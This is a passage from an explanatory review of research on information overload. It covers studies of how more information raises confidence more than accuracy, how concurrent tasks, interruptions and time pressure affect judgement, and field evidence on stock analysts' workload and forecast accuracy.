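Eight people is a very small sample. With more information, three of them became less accurate, two became more accurate, and three stayed about the same. These individual changes mean little, because 17% of 40 races is only about seven winners, and a difference of two or three could easily be luck. The study could also have missed a real gain of a few percentage points in average accuracy. The rise in confidence is better supported, because it occurred in all eight people. If each had been as likely to lose confidence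 as to gain it, all eight would gain it in only one study out of 256.

The handicappers also judged races a second time. In the part of the talk transcribed in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), Slovic reports that they often changed their rankings, and changed them more when they had more information. They therefore became less consistent as information was added, and may have used the variables less well even though their accuracy stayed flat.

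Stuart Oskamp had found a similar pattern in 1965 with 32 psychologists of varying experience. They read a case file about a fairly normal person in four parts, each covering a later period of the person's life. After each part they took the same kind of test, 25 questions about the person's personality with known answers. Their confidence rose strongly, while their accuracy hardly improved. But all the questions were about one person, and a file on someone else might have been more revealing.

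### Do people overlook their own limits?

*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. The psychologist Art Markman describes one of them in *more information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). Experts on college football predicted the winners of games between unnamed teams. They started with six statistics for each team and received six more at a time until they had 30. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 67%, but their average confidence rose from 68% to 79%, so their overconfidence grew from 5 percentage points to 12.

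Tsai and colleagues argue that confidence rises because people don't allow for the limits on how well they can use extra information. A judge who could make full use of 30 statistics would be right to feel more confident than with six. The experts may have raised their confidence as if they could make full use of all 30.

The handicappers' falling consistency suggests that people use a larger set of signals less well. Experts, like other people, also seem to overestimate how many signals they use. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes research in which stock analysts and other experts explained how they had weighted each variable. A regression on their judgements always described those judgements better than their explanations did. R. N. Shepard suggested in 1964 that people remember having considered each factor at some point, but don't notice that they seldom consider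 more than one or two at once.

But overlooking their own limits probably doesn't explain all of the rise in the experts' confidence to 79%. Suppose a perfect judge would get 68% of the games right with the first six statistics, which matches the experts' confidence with those six. Suppose also that all the statistics are equally good, that each correlates 0.3 with every other, and that everything follows a bell curve. By the formula for correlated cues, the perfect judge would then get about 71% right with all 30. Reaching 79% would require the correlation between statistics to be as low as 0.07. Football statistics surely overlap more than that, since teams that gain many yards also tend to score many points. The experts may therefore also have counted overlapping statistics as separate support, a mistake called correlation neglect.

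Markman suggests another cause. Statistics about a team don't all support the same conclusion, so having more of them makes it easier to pick those that fit a favoured one. *Bias at the racetrack* (2004) offers some evidence of this kind of bias. Participants viewed information about horses in a simulated race and rated each horse's chances three times before betting. Their ratings of the horse they eventually chose rose before they placed the bet, even when they did not expect to bet.

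### Knowing the teams' names

In *The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007), extra information raised confidence but lowered accuracy. Participants predicted the results of professional basketball games from the teams' win records and the half-time score, and half of them also learned the teams' names. Knowing the names made participants less accurate, though fans who knew them were more confident and believed the names improved their predictions. Participants who knew the names relied less on the statistics, partly because they tended to bet on familiar teams against the odds. In a final experiment with real bets, fans who knew the names earned less money but still thought the names had helped.

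Two team names add little information, but they remind a fan of players, old games and loyalties, and much of this is probably a worse guide than the half-time score. The fans gave too much weight to weak signals, which is a different problem from overload. The Turkish students did the same when they stuck with a familiar football team that was losing at half-time.

The result is also relevant to the studies of handicappers and football experts, both of which withheld names. In *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016) found that experts failed to apply their expertise to an unfamiliar version of a task they knew well, although they improved with repetition. The handicappers might have done better at a real track. Johnson, O'Brien and Sung studied bettors' judgements of 16,344 horses in 1,671 races and concluded that bettors are skilled at simplifying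 information. Still, the basketball fans did worse with names than without them, so withholding names doesn't always put experts at a disadvantage.

### Studies in which the gap did not grow

Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, found that more information reduced overconfidence. Some participants gave a range for each quantity that was supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges were too narrow, an error called overprecision, but people gave wider ranges and more accurate predictions when they had more information.

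An example with invented numbers shows how much this can help. Suppose an analyst's sales forecasts typically miss by $10 million (one standard deviation). A correct 90% range would be about $33 million wide, but the analyst gives one of $16 million, which contains the true figure only 58% of the time. With more information, the typical miss falls to $8 million and the analyst widens the range to $20 million, which contains the true figure 79% of the time. A perfectly calibrated analyst would have narrowed the range as the forecasts improved. Widening it helps here only because the original range was far too narrow.

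Most of the accounting experiments in Hartmann and Weißenberger's review found no significant link between information load and confidence, though in Belkaoui's study extra ratios made people more overconfident. The null results are hard to interpret for the same reasons as the ones for accuracy. Even steady confidence is a problem if accuracy is falling.

Oehler, Horn and Wendt (2025), in *Information Illusion*, ran an experiment that measured several kinds of confidence. They asked 196 business students to forecast the prices of three shares three months ahead and gave them a different amount of information about each share.

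| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they had the relevant information (0 to 10) | 4.0 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Expected volatility, from their price ranges | 7.3% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Expected chance of winning no prize | 73% | 75% | 76% |

With more information, the students felt better informed, but they did not narrow their price ranges, and their forecasts were no more accurate. They also became slightly less hopeful of winning a prize for accuracy, perhaps because they thought others would make better use of the extra information. This was mainly true of the less overconfident students. So feeling well informed doesn't always make people surer of their forecasts. But the stock with the least information always came first, so comparisons with it are less reliable than comparisons between the other two.

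*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) is by far the largest study, covering 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions, such as who would win an election in Taiwan. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% confident, and 63.3% of their forecasts were correct. As a question's closing date approached, confidence and accuracy both rose, and the small gap between them stayed steady. Some forecasters had an hour of training in probability, which reduced overconfidence, but the gap did not grow over time in the untrained groups either.

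These forecasters were still sometimes overconfident. When they said they were certain, they were right only 84% of the time, and they did worst when they were certain early on. The study shows that confidence can rise with accuracy when new information is useful, but this is an easier test than the one the handicappers faced. News that arrives near a deadline often settles much of the question, whereas a horse's fortieth statistic may add almost nothing. The forecasters also received regular scores.

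In *A Little Learning*, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) added a different kind of information, the correct answers to example cases. Participants studied a few cases with or without the answers, then judged new cases with two possible answers. Fischhoff and Slovic expected people who saw the answers to become overconfident.

| Task | With answers: correct / confidence | Without answers: correct / confidence |
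|---|---|---|
| European or American handwriting | 77% / 75% | 53% / 65% |
| Malignant or benign ulcers | 76% / 70% | 59% / 60% |
| Rising or falling stocks | 49% / 64% | 44% / 67% |
| Horse races | 42% / 60% | 39% / 65% |

In the first two tasks, the answers taught people how to read the cues, and their greater confidence was justified. In the last two, people learned nothing useful and were overconfident by 15 to 26 points, but those who saw the answers were no more overconfident than the rest. Evidently, people can be very overconfident about a hard task before they get much information.

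### Why the studies disagree

How people express confidence seems to explain part of the split. The handicappers and football experts chose an answer and said how likely it was to be right. They were close to calibrated at first, so a rise in confidence without a similar rise in accuracy was bound to make them overconfident. Peterson and Pitz's participants gave ranges that were too narrow from the start, so they had plenty of room to improve. Oehler and colleagues also asked for ranges and found no change in their width.

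Even small details of a question can affect confidence. *Components of probability judgment accuracy* compared three ways of asking for probabilities. One included an irrelevant cue, which increased people's confidence and overconfidence. Irrelevant white pixels had the opposite effect in the colour task. But the format can't be the whole explanation, since the geopolitical forecasters also stated probabilities and their overconfidence did not grow.

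Another possibility is that confidence rises because people judge the same case repeatedly. The handicappers, Oskamp's psychologists and the football experts all did this, receiving more information each time. They had time to convince themselves of an answer, and may have felt they should be surer after each addition. An experiment could avoid repeated judgements by giving 5 cues to one group and 40 to another. But repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough, because the geopolitical forecasters could also revise their answers as often as they liked.

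The order of the cues probably matters more for accuracy. The handicappers first saw the variables they had rated most useful, so even a perfect judge's accuracy would probably have levelled off, along with their confidence.

The handicappers' freedom to choose their own variables is a weaker explanation. The football experts and Oskamp's psychologists couldn't choose their information and still became overconfident, while the geopolitical forecasters, who gathered their own, stayed fairly well calibrated. And in *Controllability boosts neural and cognitive signatures of changes-of-mind in uncertain environments*, people who controlled what they sampled were less confident when they were seeking information. The handicappers, though, chose their variables before they saw any race, so their choices could not respond to doubts about a particular horse.

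The usefulness of the extra information accounts for the results better than order or choice does. When information clearly improved people's judgements, as it did for the geopolitical forecasters and in the handwriting task, confidence stayed close to accuracy or moved closer to it. The gap widened when people received more information but gained little from it. Oehler and colleagues' students do not fit this explanation well, because they gained nothing but kept their ranges as wide as before.

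### When the signals disagree

Confidence depends on more than the number of signals. Suppose an analyst has eight reports on each of two firms. For the first firm, all eight weakly suggest failure. For the second, five strongly suggest failure and three strongly suggest survival. A well-calibrated analyst who judges 70% of each kind of case correctly will be 70% confident, on average, in both kinds.

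People tend to be less confident when evidence is variable than when it is consistent but weak. *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* reports this difference in experiments that varied the strength and variability of visual evidence separately, even though participants were equally accurate in both conditions. When 20 people could get more information before answering, they did so more often in the condition where confidence was lower. A preregistered replication with 50 people found the same result.

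Low confidence seems to drive this search. In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, participants judged colours and could choose to see the evidence again. They did so more often in conditions where they were less confident, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy, speed, and the strength and variability of the evidence. With confidence included in the analysis, variability no longer had a significant effect of its own. This suggests disagreement within the evidence made people look again mainly by making them less sure.

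Disagreement could therefore offset the effect of quantity, and the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence also warns that contradictory information can lower an analyst's confidence. But people making quick judgements about colours have little opportunity to explain a conflict away, whereas someone reading a file can decide that a conflicting report is out of date or that its author has a grudge. The handicappers' 40 variables can't all have pointed to the same horse, yet every handicapper became more confident as the number of variables grew.

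In a medical diagnosis experiment reported in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, people who received a short piece of knowledge were 15 percentage points less likely to seek more information than people who received none, and 22 points less likely than people who received a longer explanation. A little information may make a question look settled, while a fuller account shows what is still uncertain.

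An analyst whose first three reports agree may therefore stop too soon, while one whose reports conflict will probably ask for more. That makes sense if the new reports can explain the conflict, for example by showing that one source misread the accounts. If they can't, the analyst may end up like the handicappers, more confident in the same forecast.

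## Concurrent tasks, interruptions and time pressure

In most of the experiments described so far, people made one judgement at a time and could concentrate on it. At work, the analyst might read about the furniture maker while keeping some figures in mind for a phone call, stop to answer a manager's question, and have only until noon to finish. These demands leave the analyst less memory, attention or time for the reports, even though the length and difficulty of the reports have not changed.

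### Why two tasks interfere

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people do worse at two tasks together than at each alone. In the bottleneck account, people can carry out certain mental steps, such as choosing a response, for only one task at a time, so the other task has to wait. In the shared-resource account, people work on both tasks at once, but each task gets only part of a limited capacity. The earlier example of an analyst who divides half a bit of attention between two questions follows the shared-resource account.

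Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes of undivided work to make a forecast. Six minutes in, a manager asks a question that takes four minutes to answer. If the analyst finishes the forecast first, it is ready after ten minutes and the answer after fourteen. If the analyst splits their capacity equally, both tasks go at half speed from the sixth minute and finish after fourteen. Splitting delays the forecast by four minutes without reducing the total time.

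A bottleneck delays one task, and accuracy suffers only if the analyst runs out of time or forgets something while waiting. Shared capacity slows both tasks, or makes both less accurate if the analyst doesn't slow down. If both tasks were due after ten minutes, the analyst with a bottleneck would have a complete forecast and no answer, while the analyst with shared capacity would have two unfinished pieces of work.

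When people have to respond to two simple signals in quick succession, they respond more slowly to the second signal the sooner it follows the first. In 1952, Alan Welford attributed this delay to a bottleneck, a stage of mental processing that handles only one signal at a time. Another explanation is that the two tasks share limited mental capacity. These explanations are harder to tell apart in judgements that take minutes, because people can switch between tasks every few seconds, and rapid switching looks much like sharing.

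The kind of task matters too. *The Influence of Task Interruption on Individual Decision Making* (Speier, Valacich and Vessey, 1999) uses Daniel Kahneman's 1973 distinction between capacity interference, which occurs when there is too much to process, and structural interference, which occurs when two tasks need the same mechanism, such as the eyes. An analyst would probably find it easier to listen to a colleague while looking at a chart than to read two reports at once.

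### Judging with digits in mind

Researchers often raise cognitive load by asking people to remember a number while they do something else. Alós-Ferrer, Ritschel and Achtziger (2022), in *Cognitive Load in Economic Decisions*, explain the method using Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, which has separate stores for words and images and an executive that directs attention. Digits fill the verbal store, and a pattern of dots fills the visual one. Making up random numbers aloud is especially demanding and occupies the executive.

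Deck and Jahedi (2015), in *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Economic Decision Making*, surveyed earlier experiments and ran two new ones. Ball, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of cognitive load on economic decision-making*, repeated the first new experiment in a preregistered study, using the original software. The original participants came from the University of Arkansas, and the 198 in the replication came from Virginia Tech. In both studies, participants saw a one-digit or eight-digit number for three seconds, did a short task, and then typed the number from memory. They could earn $22 for recalling the number correctly and $12 for a correct answer when the task was arithmetic, so they had good reason to put memory first.

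| Share correct | Arkansas: 1 digit | Arkansas: 8 digits | Virginia Tech: 1 digit | Virginia Tech: 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 98% | 97% | 98% | 95% |
| Multiplication | 72% | 56% | 74% | 59% |
| Counting letters in a grid | 50% | 41% | 40% | 32% |
| Recalling the number | 96% | 43% | 95% | 36% |

Holding eight digits in memory reduced accuracy in multiplication by about 15 percentage points but barely affected addition. Working out 7 × 48 means keeping 280 in mind while calculating 56, which competes with remembering the digits. Weighing several signals mentally also requires a running total, so it may be closer to multiplication than to addition.

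The 15 points may understate the effect of a full load, because participants forgot the long number more than half the time. It's also unclear how much the arithmetic harmed their memory, since they never had to recall eight digits without another task in between. A participant can do well at multiplication by giving up on the number, but not while rehearsing it constantly. Ball and colleagues suggest that the two groups of students may have divided their effort differently.

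Such differences could help explain why other results did not replicate. Deck and Jahedi's students chose risky options about five percentage points less often while remembering eight digits, but Ball and colleagues found almost no change and also failed to reproduce an effect on patience. The effect on arithmetic is therefore fairly secure, but the effects on preferences, which have no right answers, are not.

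A second task also harms some people's performance more than others'. At Virginia Tech, accuracy in multiplication fell by 7 points among engineering students and by 20 among liberal arts students, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. In *Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load in Novel Task Performance*, Brouwers, Wiggins and colleagues (2016) found that a second task during a rail control simulation slowed people who were poor at using cues more than people who were good at it, which fits Miller's point about chunks.

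### Updating beliefs under load

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested 60 people on a task closer to judgement. The task used two urns, whose contents depended on which of two equally likely situations applied. In the first, the left urn had four black balls and two white ones, and the right urn had six black balls. In the second, the left urn had two black balls and four white ones, and the right urn had six white balls. Participants drew a ball, put it back, and then chose an urn for a second draw. They earned money for each ball they drew of one colour, say black.

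Suppose someone draws a black ball, which wins, from the left urn. The chance of the first situation rises to two-thirds, so the chance of drawing black next is 67% from the right urn and 56% from the left. The person should therefore switch urns after winning. After a white ball, the chance of black is 33% from the right urn and 44% from the left, so the person should stay after losing. Many people do the opposite, because it feels natural to stay with an urn that has just won and leave one that has just lost.

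| After a first draw from the left urn | No second task | Repeating "and" aloud | Naming random digits aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong choices | 50% | 67% | 53% |
| Average time to choose | 2.7 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 1.7 seconds |

Neither increase in errors was statistically significant, but with only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real one. The choice times are more informative because, under either account of interference, people who kept the same method should have chosen more slowly, or at best equally fast. They chose faster, although the difference just missed significance for the group naming digits, so they had probably switched to an easier rule. When the first ball came from the right urn, the habit and the correct answer agreed. In that case neither second task made people faster, and naming random digits slowed them from 1.1 seconds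 to 1.6.

However, people can decide faster under load without choosing differently. In three voting experiments by the same researchers, load sped up decisions in five of six comparisons but changed how people voted in only one.

### From rules to remembered examples

If people under load switch to an easier method, the effect on accuracy depends on which method suits the task. Hoffmann, von Helversen and Rieskamp (2013), in *Deliberation's Blindsight*, showed that load can improve judgement. Their participants judged cases from several cues. People can do this with a rule, weighting each cue and combining the results, or by similarity, recalling past cases that resemble the new one. A rule takes more working memory because the person has to keep track of the weights and the total.

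Cognitive load pushed people towards judging by similarity instead of by a rule. This made their judgements more accurate in one task, which suited similarity and could not be done well with a rule, but less accurate in another that suited a rule.

An invented example shows how each method can perform best. Suppose a bank loses $1 million on a failed firm with neither high debt nor falling cash, $4 million if the firm has one of these warning signs, and $16 million if it has both. Each sign multiplies the loss by four. An analyst who assumes that each sign adds a fixed amount will be wrong every time, even with the best weights. The table assumes that the four combinations of signs are equally common.

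| Warning signs | Actual loss | Best adding rule | Similar past case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1 million | −$1.25 million | $1 million |
| One | $4 million | $6.25 million | $4 million |
| Both | $16 million | $13.75 million | $16 million |

Now suppose that each sign adds $3 million, so a firm with both costs the bank $7 million. An analyst who knows the rule gets this right without having seen such a firm, but one who relies on similarity and has seen only firms with one sign or neither will guess about $4 million.

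Load helped in the first kind of task because it stopped people from putting effort into a method that didn't work, so it should help less if they would have dropped that method anyway. *Building Memory Representations for Exemplar-Based Judgment*, which describes a task about the toxicity of imaginary bugs, notes that people tend to rely on remembered examples when they can't apply a simple adding rule. An analyst also needs a good stock of past cases with known outcomes, which laboratory participants get through training.

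Other evidence makes it doubtful that load generally moves people away from rules. In *The Effect of Concurrent Auditory Working Memory Task in Auditory Category Learning* (2025), people learned to sort sounds into categories. Some categories followed a rule based on one feature, while others required integrating several. Doing a memory task at the same time made people slower and less accurate on both kinds. When the categories required integration, fewer people used an integrating strategy under load. The load seems to have kept people using rules that didn't fit, the reverse of what Hoffmann and colleagues found. The results may still be compatible, because integrating features of a sound differs from recalling a similar case.

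People also differ in whether they prefer to use rules or examples. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* presents this preference as a lasting trait that is independent of working memory. That counts slightly against the idea that people use examples when they run short of working memory. But a study of differences between people can't show what happens when the same person takes on a second task.

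In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, people made judgements while under load, and whether the load helped depended on the task. This result is also distinct from a popular claim that people make better complex choices after a period of distraction, supposedly because they deliberate unconsciously. Calvillo and Penaloza (2009) failed to reproduce that effect in *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?*

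### Interruptions

Speier and colleagues studied interruptions with 238 students on a production management course. In the simple tasks, students looked up figures, did easy sums or spotted trends in a work schedule. In one complex task, they ranked six possible warehouse sites using five cost estimates for each. In the other, they planned paint production and staffing from forecasts.

During some tasks, the screen cleared and showed a message that the student's manager wanted a piece of information. The student found it, entered it and returned to the main task. Students in the uninterrupted group answered the same questions before or after the main tasks, so both groups had the same total work. The times below exclude the interruptions. Accuracy is a standardised score, so a difference of 1 is about one standard deviation.

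| Task and interruptions | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, none | 0.18 | 110 seconds |
| Simple, four | 0.29 | 91 seconds |
| Complex, none | 0.13 | 608 seconds |
| Complex, four | 0.08 | 761 seconds |
| Complex, four (second experiment) | 0.22 | 831 seconds |
| Complex, twelve (second experiment) | 0.05 | 1,703 seconds |

Interrupted students did the simple tasks about 18% faster, with no significant change in accuracy, but they were slower and less accurate on complex tasks. Speier and colleagues propose that an interruption raises arousal and narrows attention, so people drop some cues. These cues are mostly irrelevant in a simple task, but some of them matter in a complex one. People also have to reread what they have forgotten each time they return to the task.

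The evidence on speed is much stronger than the evidence on accuracy. Four interruptions lowered accuracy in the complex tasks by 0.05, a tiny difference given how much the students varied, and it was statistically significant only after adjustments for expertise, spatial ability and gender. The drop from four interruptions to twelve was larger, at 0.17. But that analysis also adjusted for how well students handled the interruptions, which the number of interruptions had affected. Students with twelve interruptions spent 21 seconds on each instead of 38 and made more errors.

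Interruptions also slowed students more when they involved different data from the main task. Students took 1,842 seconds on the complex tasks when the data differed, compared with 1,317 when the data were the same, but accuracy did not differ significantly. So a question about the furniture maker's debt should delay the analyst less than a question about another firm, although memory experiments have found that similar material is easier to confuse.

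### Does each further task cost more?

In Speier and colleagues' first experiment, four interruptions added 153 seconds to the complex tasks, or about 38 seconds each. In the second, going from four to twelve added 871 seconds, or about 109 seconds for each extra one. The later interruptions therefore seem to have added nearly three times as much time each. With twelve, students had less uninterrupted time to remember where they were in the problem, so they may have been interrupted again before they had fully recovered. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different students.

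The urn task shows a different pattern. People who named random digits made fewer errors than people who repeated one word, even though naming digits should have been harder. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that a strong enough load can disrupt the easy habit as well as careful reasoning. The groups were small, so the difference could also be due to chance.

Neither result shows how people handle several extra tasks at once, because the twelve interruptions were short tasks done in turn and naming digits was one harder task. In the complex tasks, students could also calculate the best solution from reliable figures, so they did not have to resolve conflicting signals. To test the analyst's situation, an experiment would need to give people the same firms with five or twenty cues, add zero, one or two other tasks, and score the forecasts against what happened to the firms. It would also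 need to score the other tasks, because people can keep up their performance on one task by neglecting another.

### Time pressure as load per minute

The time and capacity definitions of overload predict different effects of deadlines. An analyst who has two hours to read forty reports can spend three minutes on each, the same as one who has an hour to read twenty. If only the time per report matters, both should do equally well, but if capacity matters too, the forty reports should be harder. Researchers can test this only by varying the number of signals and the time independently.

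Davis and Davis (1996) used a task from earlier research on internal auditors, who classified reports as high or low risk. The amount of information alone did not affect how consistent people's decisions were, but the amount per unit of time did. Surprisingly, consistency fell and then rose as people had more to process per minute.

People under heavy time pressure may become more consistent because they use very little of the available information. An analyst who predicts failure for every firm with high debt is consistent, but misses whatever the other signals would have added. The rise in consistency therefore doesn't show that people judged better under heavy time pressure.

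In a 1980 experiment, Snowball measured how closely participants agreed when they predicted cash flows from annual reports with more or less detailed footnotes. Some participants had less time than others. Agreement seemed lower with less time, but the effect only approached statistical significance. Hirsch and Volnhals, who reported the inverted U in a structured task, also restricted time to raise load. The few accounting studies that relate available time to accuracy suggest, on balance, that more time helps. But in a laboratory study of groups, Meyer and colleagues found that information load affected decision quality and time pressure did not.

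How much a deadline harms accuracy probably depends on whether people change their method in time. In the earlier comparison of two firms, full weighting took 29 mental operations and take-the-best took 6, so an analyst with time for only 20 could finish take-the-best but not full weighting. In simulations with time limits, Payne, Bettman and Johnson found that several simple rules were clearly more accurate than full weighting. When they tracked what people looked at, people under time pressure changed their methods in much the way that had worked well in the simulations. An analyst who starts a full comparison and runs out of time halfway may do worse than one who planned to check only the best signal.

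## Evidence from working forecasters and other professionals

An experimenter can give two groups the same case and change only the number of signals or tasks. Load at work is not random, because employers give some people more work than others and some cases generate more paperwork. A simple comparison of busy and idle professionals can therefore overstate or understate the effect of load.

Suppose that following sixteen firms instead of eight adds 2 cents to a stock analyst's typical error in forecasting earnings per share. Suppose employers also give the larger portfolios to their best analysts, whose errors would be 3 cents smaller than other analysts' at the same workload. The busier analysts' errors will then be 1 cent smaller, even though the extra firms make their forecasts less accurate.

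Cases also differ in difficulty, and harder ones may attract more information. A furniture maker in trouble may attract forty reports while a stable one attracts ten. If analysts miss the troubled firm's earnings by 30 cents and the stable firm's by 10, errors will be larger where there was more information, even if the extra thirty reports reduced the troubled firm's error from 50 cents to 30.

### What a convincing study needs

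Researchers can account for some cases being harder than others by comparing forecasts of the same outcome, made at about the same time, by people with different loads. They can account for differences between people by comparing the same person's work at busy and quiet times. Both comparisons usually rely on fixed effects, which give each group in the data (such as all forecasts for one firm in one quarter) its own baseline, so the regression uses only differences within each group.

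A remaining problem is that people arrange their own work. Someone who saves the dull cases for a busy afternoon will do worse on them for reasons unrelated to load. The best test therefore uses load from an event that neither the forecaster nor the case affects, such as a crisis at another firm the analyst follows. If load is the cause, accuracy should drop during the crisis and recover afterwards.

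Stock analysts are good subjects for this kind of research because several of them forecast the same firm's earnings, each makes many forecasts, and the firm later reports the true figure.

### How many firms an analyst follows

Clement (1999), in *Analyst Forecast Accuracy*, found that analysts were less accurate when they followed more firms and more industries, and more accurate when they had more experience or worked for a larger employer. Clement compared each analyst with others who forecast the same firm in the same year. This controls for most of the difference in how hard firms are to forecast, but not for other differences between analysts with large and small portfolios.

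Kini, Mian and colleagues (2006), in *On the Structure of Analyst Research Portfolios and Forecast Accuracy*, tried to correct for that second difference. They studied analysts in 53 countries outside the United States from 1996 to 2002. When they took portfolios as given, analysts who covered several countries or sectors were neither more nor less accurate than specialists. They then estimated how likely each analyst was to have a varied portfolio, using factors such as the size of the local stock market and how closely its shares moved together. After they corrected for unobserved reasons behind the choice of portfolio, varied portfolios were associated with better accuracy.

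Covering a second sector may give an analyst useful information about the first. An analyst who follows shipping companies, for example, is better placed to judge how many orders a shipbuilder will get. Brokers also seem to assign varied portfolios mainly where specialising would save little effort. But the correction works only if the factors that predict an analyst's portfolio don't affect accuracy in other ways, and earnings may simply be easier to forecast in markets where firms' fortunes move together.

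Kini and colleagues tested variety, not quantity. An analyst can follow ten firms in one sector or ten firms in five, so their result challenges Clement's finding on industries more than the finding on firms. Evidence on the number of firms is mixed as well. Later research on more than a million forecasts again found that analysts with more firms were less accurate, but a study of forecasts issued during working hours found no detectable relationship once it allowed for other characteristics. (Both studies come up again below, because their main subject was a different kind of load.)

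### Longer and more complex disclosures

Impink, Paananen and Renders (2021), in *Regulation-induced Disclosures*, measured information load with an index of how much extra disclosure regulation had required in each firm's 10-K, the annual report that American listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On average, analysts took longer to respond to firms with a higher index, made less accurate forecasts for them and disagreed more with one another.

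The relationship between required disclosures and the quality of analysts' forecasts was negative on average, but it followed an inverted U. Forecasts improved as disclosures increased from a low level, but beyond some point they became slower, less accurate and more dispersed. Because the average relationship was negative, a good part of the data probably lies beyond the peak. The harm was greater for analysts who had less experience, followed more firms or had fewer resources, as one would expect if limited processing capacity were the cause.

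This is the closest field counterpart to the laboratory curves, and unlike the island game that produced the original inverted U, it measures accuracy. But regulators don't assign disclosure requirements at random. A rule on derivatives lengthens reports only for firms that use derivatives, and those firms may be harder to forecast regardless of report length.

Two related studies have the same trouble separating the effects of a firm's reporting from how hard the firm is to forecast. *The Effect of Accounting Reporting Complexity on Financial Analysts* found that complex accounting was associated with less accurate forecasts and more disagreement, though less so among analysts who knew the firm well or focused on fewer industries. Complexity in derivatives, pensions and assets reported at fair value was each associated with lower accuracy. In *Information overload?*, Zhang found that analysts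 disagreed more about firms that filed more with the SEC, and reports a negative effect on accuracy. The result on disagreement held with firm and year fixed effects, so it doesn't come from permanent differences between simple and complicated firms. It could still come from changes within a firm, since a firm that takes over a rival becomes harder to forecast in the same year that its filings grow.

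Disclosure can also affect accuracy without changing anyone's mental load. Tseng (2022), in *Do Corporate Disclosures Constrain Strategic Analyst Behavior?*, used a randomly assigned change in how quickly and cheaply investors could get mandatory disclosures. Analysts' forecasts became more accurate and less optimistic, but also less informative. These effects were larger among analysts with stronger motives to slant their forecasts, which suggests that they became more careful when investors could check their work. When a study finds that accuracy rises with disclosure, the rise may therefore reflect more honest forecasts as well as better-informed ones.

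### Announcements that coincide

Analysts have little control over when firms announce their earnings. *Concurrent Earnings Announcements and Analysts' Information Production* (Driskill, Kirk and Tucker, 2020) compared analysts who had another firm announcing on the same day with analysts who did not. Those with a second announcement were less likely to issue a prompt forecast of the first firm's next quarter, slower to issue share recommendations, and less likely to ask questions on the firm's conference call. Among analysts who did issue a prompt forecast, those with more announcements that day did less thorough work.

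Busy analysts tended to focus on firms about which plenty of information was already available. A report on an obscure firm would probably reduce total uncertainty more, but analysts may have other goals, such as pleasing clients who hold shares in the well-known firms.

Coinciding announcements are an imperfect test because analysts know the dates in advance and can plan for them. If the two firms are competitors, the second announcement also adds relevant information as well as extra work.

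### Shocks in unrelated industries

Bourveau, Garel and colleagues (2022) come nearest to the ideal design in *When attention is away, analysts misplay*. They used 1,110,420 forecasts by 11,622 analysts between 1985 and 2015. For each quarter, they identified which of twelve industries had the highest and lowest share returns, assuming that these industries would demand analysts' attention. They then estimated how much this was likely to distract each analyst from each of the other firms they covered.

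Suppose an analyst follows six furniture makers and four oil producers, and oil has the worst returns of any industry that quarter. Four of the ten firms are in an industry likely to distract the analyst, so the analyst's distraction score for each furniture maker is 40%. An analyst who follows only furniture makers scores zero. Both analysts forecast the same furniture maker's earnings with the same public information, and oil's poor returns have no direct connection with furniture.

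Bourveau and colleagues counted analysts as distracted if their distraction score was 20% or more, which covered 6% of cases. Distracted analysts' forecasts were on average 1.4% less accurate than those of other analysts following the same firm in the same quarter. The distracted analysts also revised their forecasts less often. As expected, distraction in the previous or next quarter made no difference to accuracy.

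A loss of 1.4% is small, about an eighth of a cent a share on the median forecast error of 9 cents in the data. But other known influences on accuracy are small too, and this one is about as large as the benefit of five more years' experience with a firm. The estimate shrinks but remains statistically significant when each analyst has a separate baseline for each quarter. It is only marginally significant when each pairing of analyst and firm has a separate baseline.

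The effect appeared only among analysts with larger than average portfolios (the median was eleven firms), which fits the idea of limited capacity. It also appeared only the first time an analyst went through such a shock. Bourveau and colleagues conclude that analysts learn to cope, but those who cope badly may instead have left the profession before a second shock.

### Accuracy over a day of forecasts

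Load can also build up as people make one judgement after another. If the quality of their judgements declines as a result, psychologists call this decision fatigue. In *Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts* (2018, final version 2019), Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues looked for it in 386,924 earnings forecasts that analysts issued between 9 a.m. and 7 p.m. from 2002 to 2015.

They scored each forecast by how many standard deviations its error fell below the median error of analysts following the same firm within the same 90 days. The table gives the raw average scores by the forecast's place in the analyst's day.

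| Forecast | Relative accuracy | Moved towards the consensus | Reissued an old forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 28% | 57% |
| Second | 0.39 | 30% | 64% |
| Third | 0.24 | 32% | 74% |
| Fourth | 0.19 | 35% | 82% |
| Fifth or later | 0.11 | 38% | 90% |

As the day goes on, analysts' forecasts get worse and analysts rely more on what others think or on what they themselves thought before. There is only weak evidence that they also round their forecasts more when tired. The share of rounded forecasts stayed at around 30%, and more careful tests showed an increase only in a smaller sample.

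The raw averages exaggerate the effect because they compare different analysts on different days. On 86% of the days in the data, the analyst issued only one forecast, so the first row consists mostly of days with no second forecast. Regressions measure the loss of accuracy per unit of the logarithm of a forecast's place in the analyst's sequence that day. The loss is 0.225 standard deviations across all analysts, 0.169 when each analyst has their own baseline, and 0.067 when each analyst has a separate baseline for each day. About 70% of the original relationship therefore reflects which analysts issue many forecasts and on which days.

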